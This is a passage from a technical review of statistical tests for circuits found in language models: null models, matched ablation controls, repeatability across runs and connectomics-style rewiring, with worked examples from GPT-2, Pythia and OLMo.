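The minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing an edge that doesn't matter. To produce these reference edges, the test adds a random path from the embeddings to the logits, removes one of the new edges, and measures the change. It repeats this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for each circuit edge is that removing it has a larger effect than removing 90% of the reference edges. After a Bonferroni correction across edges, rejecting the null hypothesis for even one edge means that the circuit is not minimal.

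The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths until it reaches a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. To reject this at the 0.05 level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The test of partial necessity works the same way, but compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random ones.

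### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits that a compiler had written into a transformer's weights and four that researchers had found in trained models. The four from trained models handle induction, the indirect-object task, completing a date range with a later year ("greater-than"), and naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation ("docstring").

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Independence p-value | Minimality |
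|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (two) | none, scores identical | 1.000 | passes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | passes |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | conflicting reports |
| Indirect object | 24% | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | fails |

All four trained circuits fail the equivalence test because they do worse than the full model on most inputs. The induction circuit passes the other two strict tests. According to the caption of the paper's summary table, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis, which would reverse these results. The caption must be wrong, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis. In the text and appendix, a circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

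The paper is also inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text calls it minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the reference edges. The other two circuits are more clearly not minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

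The equivalence test's formula, if read literally, would fail the compiled circuits, because they match the full model exactly and so never beat it. Shi and colleagues leave these circuits out of the calculation and count them as passing by design. The greater-than circuit's p-value is 0.000 because they divide the number of extreme shuffles by the total number of shuffles, which Phipson and Smyth warn can produce a p-value of zero.

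### Passing for lack of data

In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data are too weak to reject that hypothesis. For example, a circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 inputs passes the equivalence test with a p-value of 0.18. An equally poor circuit that beats the model on 20 of 100 inputs fails, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

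Swapping the hypotheses would fix this. The null hypothesis would then be that the circuit wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, and the circuit would pass only if the data ruled out both possibilities. At the 0.05 level, a circuit would need at least about 75 inputs to pass, even if it won on exactly half of them.

The independence test has the same weakness. The induction circuit is the only trained one that passes, and its dataset has just 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure, so we can't tell whether the circuit contains everything relevant or the test had too little data. A rejection can also be ambiguous, because the remaining network might do poorly on the same inputs as the full model, for instance because they contain rare words, even if it has lost most of its ability to do the task.

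In the minimality test, correcting for multiple testing makes a circuit more likely to pass, because a stricter threshold makes unnecessary edges harder to detect. The number of reference edges matters more. In a circuit with 50 edges, an edge counts as necessary if its effect is larger than those of about 870 of 1,000 reference edges (87%). With only 20 reference edges, its effect would need to be larger than those of just 13 (65%).

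The induction circuit also had an advantage in the minimality test because ACDC found it by pruning edges with little effect, which is close to what the test measures.

### The choice of random circuits

The difficulty of the sufficiency test depends on which random circuits are used. Random circuits of the same size are usually easy to outperform, because most of them leave out nearly everything the task needs. Outperforming them also doesn't show that the discovered circuit is the only one that works, because circuits with different edges can do the same job, as Makou and colleagues found for a copying task.

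Larger random circuits make the test harder. The induction and docstring circuits are more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits are more faithful than random circuits with 90%. The 90% comparison is less demanding than it seems, because a random circuit of that size still lacks about 10% of the edges that matter. If a random circuit keeps each edge independently with probability $r$, it contains all $k$ edges of the tested circuit with probability $r^k$, which is 0.5% for $r = 0.9$ and $k = 50$. So the random circuit is usually missing several important edges and may perform badly for that reason alone.

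Shi and colleagues interpret their results by looking at how often a random circuit contains the whole tested circuit. If only the tested circuit matters, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The two rates follow roughly similar curves as the random circuits grow, more closely for induction than for docstring.

Random circuits should also be evaluated in the same way as the discovered one. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, instead of only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues found that this raises a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Giving these extra edges only to the discovered circuit would make the comparison meaningless.

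When researchers compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random circuits, they have to decide whether the random circuits may include parts of the one being tested. Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four trained circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage.

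Drawing controls only from outside the circuit can make a random set of components look unusually important. Suppose one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is essential to a task and the others do nothing. A random set of 30 heads has a 21% chance of including the essential head. When it does, removing the set does more damage than removing any control drawn from the other 114 heads. A test at the 0.05 level would therefore reject the null hypothesis for at least 21% of random sets. Drawing from all 144 heads avoids this, because about 21% of the controls would also contain the essential head. Controls that exclude the circuit can still show that its heads matter more than the others, but the circuit's rank among them is not a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the circuit is a random set.

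Removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit by replacing its signals with those from altered text did more damage than replacing the signals in the entire model. One likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the altered text, while replacing only part of the network mixes signals from two texts and can push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues did not see this effect when they replaced the signals with zeros.

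Faithfulness is also an imperfect test statistic. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size by their behaviour on held-out inputs. In one group of circuits, faithfulness ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 24.4% of comparisons when the researchers replaced missing signals with ones from other inputs, and in 46.2%, close to chance, when they used average signals. A circuit that beats random ones on faithfulness can therefore still be worse than another plausible candidate.

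### Matching size, layer, norm and activity

A matched random control is a random set of heads that shares properties with the circuit, such as size and layer, that could affect how much damage removing the heads does for reasons unrelated to the task. Removing more heads generally does more harm. Removing almost any group of heads in the first layers can be destructive, because all later layers depend on how the first layers process the token embeddings.

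*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows how much the layer can matter. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters, replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, and measured the loss of accuracy. The controls were ten random sets of the same size, drawn from the unselected heads in the same layers. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence such as the days of the week.

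| Model and task | Accuracy lost, selected heads (points) | Accuracy lost, ten controls (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, greater-than | 69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Pythia 1B, indirect object | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMoE, indirect object | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo 1B, successor | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Pythia 1B, successor | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMoE, successor | 2 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

In OLMo, all five heads selected for the successor task are in layer 0. Removing them lowers performance by 81 points, while removing five random heads from that layer lowers it by 57.5 points on average. The difference is only 1.3 standard deviations, so the 81-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks without controls. Xu's earlier comparison used a single control, which made the selected heads look twice as damaging as random ones. With the average of ten controls, the ratio is 1.4.

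Xu concludes that controls from the same layer are a weak test for layer-0 heads. These controls vary so much that even a real circuit may not stand out. Controls from other layers would vary less, but they would also make almost any group of layer-0 heads look important. A better option may be to test individual heads or edges. Depth isn't the only source of variation. Pythia's selected successor heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, yet one control from those layers caused a 73-point drop, nearly twice the drop from the selected heads. That control may have included a head the task depends on.

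The ratio of the two losses can also be misleading. For OLMoE on the indirect-object task, Xu reports that the loss from the selected heads is 34 times the loss from the controls. The ratio is large mainly because the controls' average loss is close to zero. If that average had been 0.1 points instead of 0.5, the ratio would have been about 180, even though the selected heads would have been no more important. The difference between the losses, 17.5 points or 3.4 standard deviations, is more informative.

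As when patching a single edge, the controls should also disturb the residual stream about as much as the circuit does. For a head $h$ whose attention-weighted value at position $t$ is $z_h(t)$, replacing that value with its mean $\bar z_h$ changes the stream by a typical amount of

$$n_h = \sqrt{\mathbb E_t\,\big\lVert W_O\,(z_h(t)-\bar z_h)\big\rVert^2}.$$

A head with a large but constant output has $n_h = 0$, so this kind of ablation does not change that output. For zero ablation, the relevant quantity is the size of the whole output.

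Many heads do little on a given input. In Xu's models, heads that attend mainly to the first token make up 43% to 78% of all heads. Random controls may therefore consist largely of heads that are nearly inactive on the task. A stricter control would draw from heads whose outputs on the task's prompts vary about as much as those of the circuit's heads.

Matching random circuits to the discovered circuit on every property at once is often impossible in a small model. Matching can also be too strict. If researchers compare a circuit of previous-token heads with other heads that attend to the previous token, the controls may do the same job, and a real circuit will look ordinary.

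### Removing a community of 30 heads

Wang used matched controls to test a community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, which he had found by dividing his graph of selected edges into densely connected groups. The community contains all five heads that he had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. As in his deletion experiments, he measured copying by how much the average loss falls when a block of random tokens is repeated. In the intact model, it falls from about 12.6 nats to 0.2. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages raised the loss on the repeated block to 11.8 and left the loss on the first block almost unchanged, which removed 94.7% of the improvement. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

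Wang chose this community because it contains the induction heads, so removing it predictably does more harm than removing sets without them. His breakdown of the community is better evidence that the other members matter.

| Heads removed | Copying lost | Controls: median | Controls: highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
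| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All except the induction heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Wang destroyed 72.9% of copying by removing the 25 other heads in the community and leaving the five induction heads intact. Removing L4H11 alone does little damage, as does removing only the remaining 24, but removing all 25 does far more damage than the sum of those two effects. This suggests that L4H11 and the 24 heads can partly replace one another. The 24 heads on their own don't stand out from their random controls, because one control set destroyed 36.1% of copying, even though the median was only 5.6%. Wang could test the community's boundary more directly by comparing the community with sets that contain the same five induction heads and 25 random others.

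He repeated the ablation in five more models, with two kinds of control. One matches the number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only the total number of heads and excludes those in the community. These runs used new random sets for GPT-2 small.

| Model | Heads in community | Copying lost | Layer-matched median | Size-matched median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
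| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first.

In GPT-Neo, removing the community destroys all copying, but removing random heads from the same layers destroys 97.1% of it, and removing random heads from anywhere outside the community destroys 63.5%. These results mainly show that copying in GPT-Neo is fragile, and give little reason to think that the community is special. Two of the 32 heads in each layer-matched control had to come from the community, which may account for part of the 97.1% but not for the 63.5%. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat and connects its fragility to the single dominant dimension of its residual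 stream.

Pythia-2.8B's layer-matched figure, 90.5%, is also high, but for a different reason. Its community holds 443 of the 1,024 heads, and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so each layer-matched control had to include 222 heads from the community. The figure is therefore weak evidence about heads outside it. The size-matched control is more useful because it removes only heads outside the community. Removing 443 of those 581 heads destroys only 2.9% of copying, so the community and the remaining 138 heads are enough for the task. This is strong evidence that the community contains the heads needed for copying, although a group with 43% of the model's heads is hardly a precise circuit.

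### What five or ten controls can show

When a circuit does more damage than every control, its rank gives a p-value of $1/(B+1)$ for $B$ controls. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/6 (0.167) with five controls or 1/11 (0.091) with ten, so neither number is enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the damage. A single test requires at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. Xu's comparison covers 12 combinations of model and task, so a Bonferroni correction with one test per combination would require 239 controls for each test.

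Researchers often report a z-score instead, which can be as large as the data allow but requires an assumption about how the controls vary. With few controls, the estimated standard deviation is itself unreliable. If the controls follow a normal distribution, the correct statistic is

$$t = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1+1/B}},$$

compared with a Student's t distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. For five controls, a z-score of 1.83 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.085, whereas a normal table gives 0.034.

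That z-score comes from Xu's *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026). To find groups of heads that tend to be active together, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on each text and whether it was above the head's median, then clustered heads whose values rose and fell together. In each test, Xu removed one group by setting its outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of equal size.

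| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss (nats) | Five controls (mean ± SD) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |

Xu counts all four as passes, though the second only as a weak one. Removing five heads from OLMo raised the loss more on repeated sequences than on natural text, but the z-score was higher on natural text, at 36.4, because the controls varied about 16 times as much on repeated sequences. The natural-text controls matched the group only in the number of heads. All five heads are in layers 0 and 1, while the controls came from any layer, so the comparison may largely reflect the importance of early heads.

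The repeated-sequence result for OLMo is also weak because the intact model predicted the right token only 1% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence about how OLMo copies when it succeeds.

The result also depends on the metric. In Pythia on natural text, the loss barely changed, but the logit of the correct token fell by 3.0 (a z-score of −52.5) and accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%. Xu suggests that later components compensate for part of the damage, and recommends reporting all three measures. That is sensible as long as researchers don't pass a circuit just because any one of them is extreme.

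### Random partitions

Random groupings can serve as controls for the method that finds a circuit as well as for the circuit. Xu clustered the heads in OLMoE and found almost no structure on natural text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Xu then divided the 2,000 texts into four groups by the subnetworks they used and clustered the heads separately within each group. In one group, the clusters scored 0.191 for agreement with an existing classification of the heads, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

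The best agreement among four smaller groups could be high by chance, so Xu divided the texts at random into four groups ten times and recorded the best agreement each time. These values averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. The observed value is 3 standard deviations above their mean, but its rank p-value is 0.091, not the 0.00 that Xu reports.

Removing the most isolated cluster of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts where Xu had found it, while removing the controls lowered it by 0.08. On the other texts, removing the cluster lowered the loss by 1.25 nats. The effect was unusually large, but removing a circuit that helps the model predict those texts should raise the loss. A test based only on the size of the effect would have accepted the cluster.

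How researchers draw random partitions can also change the result of the comparison. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor divided a model's components into groups and tested whether its output distribution splits into contributions from those groups. They called a partition feasible if no group had a negative score on their measure. They drew random partitions uniformly, with matched group sizes, or with matching based on the residual. The share of feasible partitions differed sharply across these three nulls and across models. Random partitions were often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B.

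A search algorithm found a feasible partition in all but one of the trained cases. This would be weak evidence in Llama, where random partitions often pass. The result is more impressive in Gemma, but a search can succeed where random draws fail because it tries many more promising candidates. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the search on networks with scrambled weights of matched spread. Feasibility fell sharply for both random and searched partitions, which is good evidence that the search was not creating the structure by itself.

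## Whether the same connections are found again

Beating a null model shows that chance is a poor explanation for a circuit's performance, but other circuits might beat the same null model. Researchers can look for them by repeating the search with different prompts, random seeds and settings, and checking whether it finds the same edges.

### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network takes an input $X$ of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

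$$A = X,\qquad B = X,\qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} each output $X$ when every node outside the circuit is set to 0, so all three are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but can't decide between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the nodes alike will rate them equally.

The researcher can settle the question by setting only node A to a fixed value in the full network and comparing the output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit without A predicts no change. Each cell in the table gives the output for $X = 0$, then for $X = 1$, with wrong predictions in bold.

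| | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A set to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | **0**, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, **0** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, and setting it to 0 rules out {A}. Only {A, B} remains, so preferring small circuits would have eliminated the right answer.

More data would not have helped, because the network has only two possible inputs and the faithfulness test already covers both. The problem is non-identifiability, meaning several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Estimation error, by contrast, shrinks as the data grow. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would separate the alternatives. The paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits instead of picking one.

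When either of two nodes is enough to preserve the output, discovery algorithms usually keep only one. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output, so it would drop whichever node it tried first and then have to keep the other.

This ambiguity is common in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Many of the 85 probably overlap heavily, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit creates another working circuit. But even when they kept only the sparsest circuits, more than one explanation remained. The number of explanations fell when they trained one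 network on up to four functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

### How to measure repeatability

To find out how much a circuit depends on arbitrary choices, a researcher can:

1. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and rerun the whole discovery on each.
2. Change the random seed and any arbitrary settings, such as the order in which the algorithm visits edges.
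3. Paraphrase the prompts without changing the task.
4. Vary the type of ablation and the threshold for keeping an edge.
5. Report how often each edge returns under each kind of change, along with the overlap between circuits and how faithful each one is.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

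The Jaccard index $J$ of two circuits is lower than the share of one circuit's edges that also appear in the other. Two circuits of equal size with $J = 0.56$ share 72% of their edges.

It is worth recording which edges appear together, because different patterns of variation can give similar average overlaps. Suppose each circuit has about 100 edges, of which 70 appear in every run, while 60 others each appear in half of the runs. If the 60 appear independently of one another, the average overlap is about 0.74. If they instead form two alternative pathways of 30 edges, and every run finds one or the other, each edge still appears just as often and the average overlap is 0.77. The difference shows only in individual pairs of circuits, which in the second case either match completely or have an overlap of 0.54.

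### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose two circuits each contain $k$ edges chosen at random from $N$ candidates. Each edge in one circuit has probability $k/N$ of being in the other, so the expected number of shared edges is $k^2/N$. For two circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small's 32,491-edge graph, this gives 31 shared edges and an overlap of 0.016.

If two circuits each keep a share $p$ of the graph's edges, their chance overlap is roughly $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for circuits that keep 1% of the edges and 0.82 for circuits that keep 90%, so a fixed cut-off for overlap means little without the circuits' sizes. The formula treats all edges as equally likely to be kept. Circuits concentrated in the same layers will overlap more, so a stricter baseline would match each circuit's number of edges in each layer.

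### New prompts and new settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures the repeatability of attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate each edge's effect instead of ablating edges one at a time. It tests GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, and subject-verb agreement.

Circuits from 100 bootstrap samples had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. This order is odd, because two new datasets should differ at least as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The conditions may not be comparable. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs in the bootstrap condition but only 15% in the paraphrase condition, and the paraphrase condition also leaves out the verb task.

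Some of the variation arises because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. The paper computed exact effects on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Strong edges should therefore be found again reliably, while edges near the cut-off will be found only some of the time.

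Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing the ablation and averaging methods reduced the overlap to 0.086, or three shared edges between circuits of 10 and 28. Both circuits disagree with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so faithfulness gives little reason to prefer either. On the indirect-object task, another change left an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of six and nine. But those circuits disagree with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Two circuits that match the model so poorly can easily differ, so the low overlap doesn't show that the task has two good circuits.

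The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. It also warns that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since better estimates might remove some of the instability. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. Two alternative pathways would produce this pattern, but a few borderline edges might too.

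### Circuits that share few edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They used gradient descent to find a small set of edges in GPT-2 small that performs the task when every other edge is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. On the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always scored the correct name above the incorrect one, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%.

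Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The two circuits share twice as many despite the penalty, though the paper describes this overlap as close to chance.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random seed. The circuits averaged 987 edges, and just 20 edges appeared in all of them. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is a strict test, since an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. The total number of different edges is more informative. The 20 circuits contained 6,560, whereas random circuits would contain about 15,000. The search clearly favours some edges, but the circuits still vary a lot between runs.

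Chen and colleagues argue that several such mechanisms are active during the model's normal operation, but one of their own results doesn't fit the comparison to A and B well. In the two-node network, B can still do the task after A is removed. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from GPT-2 small leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. Removing only the shared edges would help distinguish between these explanations.

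They also looked for an essential core and found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. The edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and head L10H7 to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would therefore have missed their importance.

Other discovery methods also gave varying circuits. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced circuits that averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time. With Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.064 when the circuit only had to get the answer right, but 0.340 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A more demanding target leaves fewer circuits that fit, much as the intervention on A did.

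### Different edges with the same performance

Makou and colleagues tested whether structural differences between circuits affect what they do. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three datasets per condition, this gave 75 circuits. The chance column in the table uses the formula above. The last column gives the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions, relative to the full circuit.

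| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Chance overlap | Accuracy of edges in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 14% |

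Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in every model. But most of the difference between a circuit from rare tokens and one from common tokens also appears between repeated runs within a band. A researcher who compared only one circuit from each band would see a large difference and might conclude that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways.

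The circuits also perform alike. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another dataset from its own band, it kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on average. Circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from common tokens reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones, compared with 92.1% in the other direction. They attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-token circuits.

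The last column of the table gives another reason to be wary of strict intersections. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions achieve only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including edges found in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. The connections in the running example are among the most repeatable, and 85% to 100% of that copying mechanism appears in all five conditions.

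Finding no functional difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In the six models where ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests detected the difference. On the main task, they could reliably detect a same-band advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests did not examine individual token positions or features within a head.

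### Repeatable but wrong

A method can return the same edges every time and still be biased. If ACDC always tried removing A first in the two-node network, it would return {B} on every run and never show that A works too. A score computed only from the weights selects the same edges whatever the prompts, even if those edges come from directions that many heads share.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build repeatability into the search. They delete examples from a dataset at random, run a discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. In their image experiments, they keep a component only if they are confident that it would appear in more than 95% of runs. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on the components they certify will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

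$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. Deleting 60% of images gives $r = 1$.

Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 ImageNet classes, and the resulting sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.973. High agreement is expected because every seed used the same images, changing only which ones the algorithm deleted, and each result already combined 1,000 runs. They also say that the procedure is stable by construction. The 0.973 is not comparable with the 0.561 for bootstrap samples, which came from single runs on resampled prompts.

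The guarantee also doesn't show whether the selected components are right, since an algorithm that ignored its prompts would have the same guarantee. For one greater-than circuit, the guarantee covers 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. To get it, the researchers set the deletion probability to 99%, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence that the method is useful, but they don't establish that it recovers the model's own computation. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, while the full model scored 7%. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

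### Why the edges vary

Researchers disagree about what the varying edges are. Anani and colleagues treat unstable components as mostly spurious. For example, their method excluded wrist-responding neurons from its circuit for digital watches. But the network may use wrists to recognise watches, in which case those neurons belong in an accurate account of it, even if wrists are an unreliable clue. Chen and colleagues think the alternative sets of edges are real, and that networks spread each task over many overlapping mechanisms. Makou and colleagues argue that one mechanism can appear as many sets of edges, so comparing lists of edges may be too detailed a way to tell whether two mechanisms differ.

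Some variation may also come from combining prompts that need different computations. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number and measured every edge's importance for each type in Gemma-2-2B. The importance rankings differed between problems with a longer first number and those with a longer second number. Accuracy on these mirrored problems sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that the model handles them differently. But Sun measured each type only once, so the study can't separate differences between problem types from ordinary variation between runs as cleanly as Makou and colleagues could.

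These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation for the varying edges | With more prompts | When researchers remove the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | The edges stop appearing | Nothing changes, even if they remove all of them |
| Redundant pathways | The edges keep replacing one another | Performance drops only after they remove all the alternatives |
| Different types of prompt | The edges become stable within each type | Performance drops on one type |
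| One mechanism described too finely | The edges vary, but the main heads and their roles stay the same | The same heads continue to work through other edges |

The evidence so far suggests a mixture of explanations. In Makou and colleagues' larger models, edges found in only one or two conditions add almost nothing once the more common edges are present, as expected if they are noise or redundant. Edges missing from one or two conditions can matter a great deal, yet the circuits without them still work, which suggests that other edges can replace them. The recurring previous-token and induction heads fit the idea that a single mechanism is being described in too much detail.

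Describing circuits by their heads would give more repeatable results, but keeping every outgoing edge of those heads would again inflate a circuit's accuracy. Researchers can therefore compare circuits by their heads, as long as they test each circuit using only the edges it includes.

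## Testing hubs, motifs and communities: methods from connectomics

After drawing many edges, researchers often describe the graph as a whole in terms of hubs (heads with unusually many edges), motifs (small, recurring patterns of edges) and communities (groups of heads with many edges among themselves). A graph can have all three by chance even if every edge is real, so testing edges one at a time is not enough to show that these patterns are more than chance.

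Neuroscientists have the same problem with connectomes, which are maps of the connections between a brain's neurons or regions. To test a pattern they found, they usually rewire the map at random while keeping some of its properties fixed, then check whether the pattern is still there.

### Swapping the ends of edges

Suppose a graph contains the edges a→b and c→d. Exchanging their targets gives a→d and c→b. Nodes a and c still have one outgoing edge each, and b and d still have one incoming edge each, but all four have new partners. The researcher rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing edge or connect a node to itself. Repeating the swap many times with different pairs of edges gives a degree-preserving rewiring, in which every node keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges (its degree).

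The number of swaps matters because each swap moves only two edges. After $s$ swaps per edge, about $e^{-2s}$ of the edges have never moved. It takes about 2.3 swaps per edge to bring that share down to 1%.

A null model can't test a property it holds fixed. Degree-preserving rewiring can't test for hubs, because every hub in the original graph is also a hub in the rewired one. Testing for hubs requires a null model in which degrees can vary. For motifs and communities, researchers usually want to keep the hubs and randomise the rest.

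| What the null keeps | How to build it | What a pattern beyond this null shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes and edges | Place the edges at random | The graph is not uniformly random, perhaps only because it has hubs |
| Degrees | Swap edge ends | The degrees don't explain the pattern |
| Weights and strengths (each node's total weight) | Swap edge ends, then reassign the weights so that each node's total stays about the same | Strong nodes don't explain it |
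| Distances | Swap only edges of similar length | Nearness doesn't explain it |
| Cell classes | Swap only edges that join the same two classes | The pattern depends on which individual neurons connect |

Researchers can combine these constraints, but each added constraint rules out more swaps. For example, if only one edge joins two classes, a class-preserving null can never move it.

The distance constraint matters a great deal for brains. In *Community detection in network neuroscience*, Betzel (2020) explains that long connections take up space and energy, so real brains have far fewer of them than unconstrained swaps create. He therefore calls degree-preserving nulls "excessively lenient" and describes restricting swaps to edges of similar length as an alternative.

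### Motifs and the objection from space

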